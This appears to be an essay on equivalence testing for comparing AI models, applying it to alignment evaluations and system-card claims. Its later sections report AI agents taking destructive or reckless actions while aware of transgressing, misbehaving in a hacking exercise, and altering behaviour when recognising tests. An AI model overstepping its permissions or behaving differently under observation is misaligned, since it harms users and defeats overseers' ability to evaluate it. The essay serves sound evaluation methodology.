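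The two scores were identical in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those the models got different questions right. The most extreme case was a set of 198 geography questions, on which both models scored 42.9% but the compressed one lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. The 90% interval for the difference in scores is 6.9 points either side of zero, so these scores would fail an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, even though they are identical.

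Cancellation could also hide changes in an agent. Suppose a new version stops deleting files without permission but starts emailing strangers just as often. Its overall violation rate is unchanged, but a company that kept backups to guard against deletions has no protection against the emails.

Singh split the 1,707 pairs into two groups. Of 1,398 pairs, mostly of 2023 models that volunteers had compressed, 4.9% were equivalent to within 2 points and 26.5% were significantly different. Of 309 newer pairs from a single vendor, 17.2% were equivalent and 6.1% were significantly different. Most pairs in both groups (69% and 78%) were neither, so their results were inconclusive.

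Those pass rates are low in large part because the records divide the tests into small parts. MMLU accounts for 1,311 of the pairs, and the records split it into 57 subjects with an average of about 250 questions each. At MMLU's typical discordance rate, a 90% interval from 250 questions extends 3.9 points either side, so a model could pass only if its discordance rate happened to be unusually low. On the whole benchmark, the interval would extend only about half a point. So the low pass rates don't show that developers' claims about whole benchmarks are equally weak.

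### Two sources of error that more questions do not fix

Many compression methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh compressed four models with two such methods, GPTQ and AWQ, using five samples of text, and tested each compressed model on two benchmarks. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. For one Llama model on MMLU, AWQ scored higher with four of the samples, by as much as 4.7 points, and GPTQ scored higher with the fifth, by 1.8 points.

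With 14,042 questions, swings of that size can't be due to chance in the choice of questions. The result shows that comparing two models is not necessarily enough to compare the methods that produced them. A developer who releases one agent needs to test only that agent. But to claim that a training method preserves alignment, the developer would have to train several agents with it.

Scoring can affect results even more. One model's score on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when Singh changed the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text. The stricter rule rejected answers such as "$18" because of the dollar sign. An alignment evaluation in which a program or another model scores the transcripts could have the same problem, so both agents need the same grader with the same settings.

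### A five-line reporting standard

Singh proposes that anyone who claims two models are equivalent should do five things:

1. State a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
3. Report the discordance rate beside the change in score.
4. Give the sample size next to the size the test required.
5. Release the item-level results.

Singh suggests this list for any comparison between two similar models, and nothing in it is specific to compression. However, the evidence behind it covers only answers marked right or wrong, and the sample-size tables do not apply to graded scores.

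For alignment, the fifth line is the hardest to follow. Published scenarios could end up in the training data of later models, which would then recognise the tests, and some transcripts contain dangerous material. But a paired statistical test needs only two columns of passes and failures, so a developer could publish those with a code number for each scenario and keep the text private. Outsiders could then check the arithmetic, though they would still need some transcripts to check the grading.

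### Equivalence tests in other papers

Some machine-learning researchers already follow much of this advice. In *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that a cheap model could do as well as an expensive one at turning a call centre's written rules into working software. They gave the cheap model, GPT-5.3-chat, a program that handles the repetitive parts. They set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance and compared the models on the same 635 rules, with Claude Opus 4.6 judging whether each result was valid.

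GPT-5.3-chat succeeded on 80.6% of the rules with this help, and the more expensive GPT-5.2 succeeded on 79.8% without it. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to +3.6 percentage points, so the result passes the test. The interval implies that exactly one of the two models succeeded on about 18% of the rules. At that discordance rate, 635 rules give the test almost exactly 80% power.

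Iyer and colleagues also reported the comparisons that failed. The cheap model scored 3.5 points below Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 84.1%, with an interval from −6.4 to −0.5. An ordinary significance test gave a p-value of 0.067, which researchers could have announced as no difference. Iyer and colleagues instead reported equivalence only at a margin of 7 points. The older GPT-4.1 was too far behind GPT-5.2 to pass at any margin below 12 points.

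The study still has weaknesses. It describes the 5-point margin only as a strict operating tolerance and doesn't estimate what a 5-point loss would cost a call centre. The 635 rules come from seven families of templates, so they may contain less information than 635 unrelated rules. Each model also ran only once, and the data are private.

The claim of equivalence also depends on using the judge's scores. When a program checked whether the conditions in each workflow exactly matched the correct ones, the cheap model scored 82.2% and GPT-5.2 scored 87.2%. That 5-point gap cannot pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. The judge may still be the better measure, because the program sometimes marks down logically correct answers.

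Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) provide a weaker example in *The Deterministic Horizon*. They tested whether encouraging twelve models to reason for longer helped them solve puzzles that involve tracking a list through many swaps. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and they concluded that accuracy with and without the encouragement was equivalent within 5 points.

Guo and colleagues' test used only three average scores per condition, one from each run. All three runs used the same puzzles, with settings meant to make the models give identical answers, so the scores differed only because of small irregularities in the computing. Those differences don't show how much scores would vary on other puzzles. In an appendix, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not independent and call the equivalence claim "suggestive".

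They could have run a much better test without questioning the models again, because each condition had up to 5,000 puzzles. They had recorded the result for each puzzle but hadn't linked the results across conditions. Their conclusion is probably still right. If we treat the conditions as separate samples of 2,500 puzzles each, GPT-4o's gain of 0.8 points has a 90% interval from about −1.3 to 2.9, well inside the margin.

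A third study, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), shows that models can be equivalent to each other without being good. In it, 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched an expert's answer. Eight of the models had average deviations between 77.6% and 80.5%. All 28 pairings of these eight passed an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, and 24 passed with a 3-point margin. But random ratings would have given an average deviation of 50%, so people judged all eight to be far from the expert's answers. Aledhari and colleagues note that a valid answer can also differ from the expert's, which makes it even harder to tell how good the models are.

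### Comparisons in Anthropic's system cards

Claims about alignment are usually less precise. In the summary of the June card for Mythos 5, Anthropic calls the model's behaviour "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and "slightly behind Mythos Preview". The summary gives no margin or interval for either comparison, so a reader can't tell how much worse a model must be to count as "slightly behind" rather than "roughly comparable".

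The same summary is more informative about malicious attacks on agents. It calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and adds that Mythos 5 scored between them on tests of coding and computer use. The other two scores at least set upper and lower limits on Mythos 5's score, although chance could have affected all three.

The table sets Anthropic's comparisons beside the two equivalence claims from research papers.

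| Claim | Measure | Stated closeness | Interval | Number of tests | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with extra software matches GPT-5.2 | Valid workflows, according to an AI judge | 5 points | −2.0 to +3.6 points | 635 rules | The system's developers |
| Encouraging longer reasoning makes no difference | Correct puzzles | 5 points | Standard deviations only | 3 runs per condition | Researchers mostly unconnected to the models |
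| Mythos 5 is close to Opus 4.8 | Tests of its behaviour | "Roughly comparable" | None in the summary | None in the summary | The developer, with some outside testing |
| Fable 5.1 is close to Mythos 5 on self-harm, without the app's instructions | Appropriate responses in long conversations | Comparable | 14 points either side of each rate | About 50 each, judging by the interval | The developer |
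| Opus 5 is no worse than Fable 5 | Alignment properties in general | "No new concerning" properties | None with the claim | None with the claim | The developer |

The claim about Opus 5 also depends on an earlier conclusion. In its July card, Anthropic started from its assessment that Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk" and added that Opus 5 showed nothing new of concern. By the time it released Fable 5.1, Anthropic had raised its rating of alignment risk to "low" after the cybersecurity incidents, so even if Opus 5 was no worse than Fable 5, that was less reassuring than before.

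Anthropic sometimes infers that two models are similarly aligned instead of testing it. When it announced the June models, it wrote that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" to that of Mythos 5 because they are the same underlying model. This is a sensible starting point, but identical weights do not guarantee similar behaviour in use, because an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and safeguards. The card also covers tests of Fable with its safeguards on.

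Comparisons between generations can also mislead if the newer model recognises more tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and an AI judge scored whether this had influenced a real choice. The judge found such an influence in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

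Suppose both models behaved perfectly in the transcripts where awareness influenced them, and behaved as they would in real use in all the others. If the audit found the same rate of misconduct for both, Mythos 5.2 would misbehave about 14% more often than the other model in real use, because 0.65/0.57 is about 1.14. The true effect could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

### How a better-behaved model can be riskier

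Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin", but also wrote that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". *Section 4a*, an online summary of the model's card, explains that a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often. In the card, Anthropic reports a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Claude Opus 4.6.

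The expected harm from an agent is the number of tasks it does, times the share in which it misbehaves, times the average harm per failure. Suppose an old agent misbehaves in 1% of tasks and causes $1,000 of damage each time, or $10 per task on average. A new agent misbehaves in 0.2% of tasks, but people trust it with their company's servers, and each failure costs $20,000. Its average harm is $40 per task, even though it would easily pass a non-inferiority test on how often it misbehaves.

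According to *Overview*, part of the same online summary, Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.8% of tests, compared with 25% for a model two generations earlier. If these rates carried over to real use, the average harm per destructive action would have to grow more than 31-fold to cancel out the improvement. That would be surprising for a model that people use to edit documents, but it is possible for one that can break into computer systems or influence safety research, and the test results cannot rule it out.

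A claim that a new model is as safe as the old one has to account for the harm from each failure, including any extra harm the new model could do with wider access.

### Should developers rely on judgement?

Anthropic bases its conclusions about safety on several kinds of evidence. The Mythos 5 card, for example, includes the company's own tests, reports from pilot users, and outside testing. In the August risk report, the alignment assessment is only one of four arguments for one of Anthropic's eight main claims.

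It makes sense to combine evidence this way because the different kinds of evidence have no common unit, and a single finding can matter more than an average. For example, Anthropic found that when Mythos 5 acted recklessly or destructively for a user, its internal activity indicated that it was aware of doing something transgressive. In a tally of failures, such an action would be counted the same as an honest mistake, even though the two are different evidence about the model.

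A wide range of evidence can also reveal problems that better statistics on a single test would miss. In the UK hacking exercise that Anthropic later investigated, Mythos 5 misbehaved so often that 13 runs would have had about a 95% chance of showing the problem at least once. But evaluators had to put the model in that kind of situation to find it, and a precise equivalence test on other scenarios could have passed the model.

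The main weakness of an overall judgement is that it is hard to prove wrong. If one measure gets worse, a developer can give more weight to another, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have used the same weights if the results had been reversed. Verbal ratings make the judgement even harder to check. The summary of the Mythos 5 card originally rated alignment risk "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" about two weeks later to match the body of the card. Without a definition of either rating, someone reading only the summary could not have noticed the mistake.

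Developers can use both equivalence tests and judgement. They could set a margin for each kind of misconduct they can count, publish the interval, and explain how the other evidence affects their conclusion. Before testing, they could also list findings that would change their minds however good the average score, such as any attempt to disable monitoring. They would still have to use judgement, but outsiders could see when a result counted against their conclusion.
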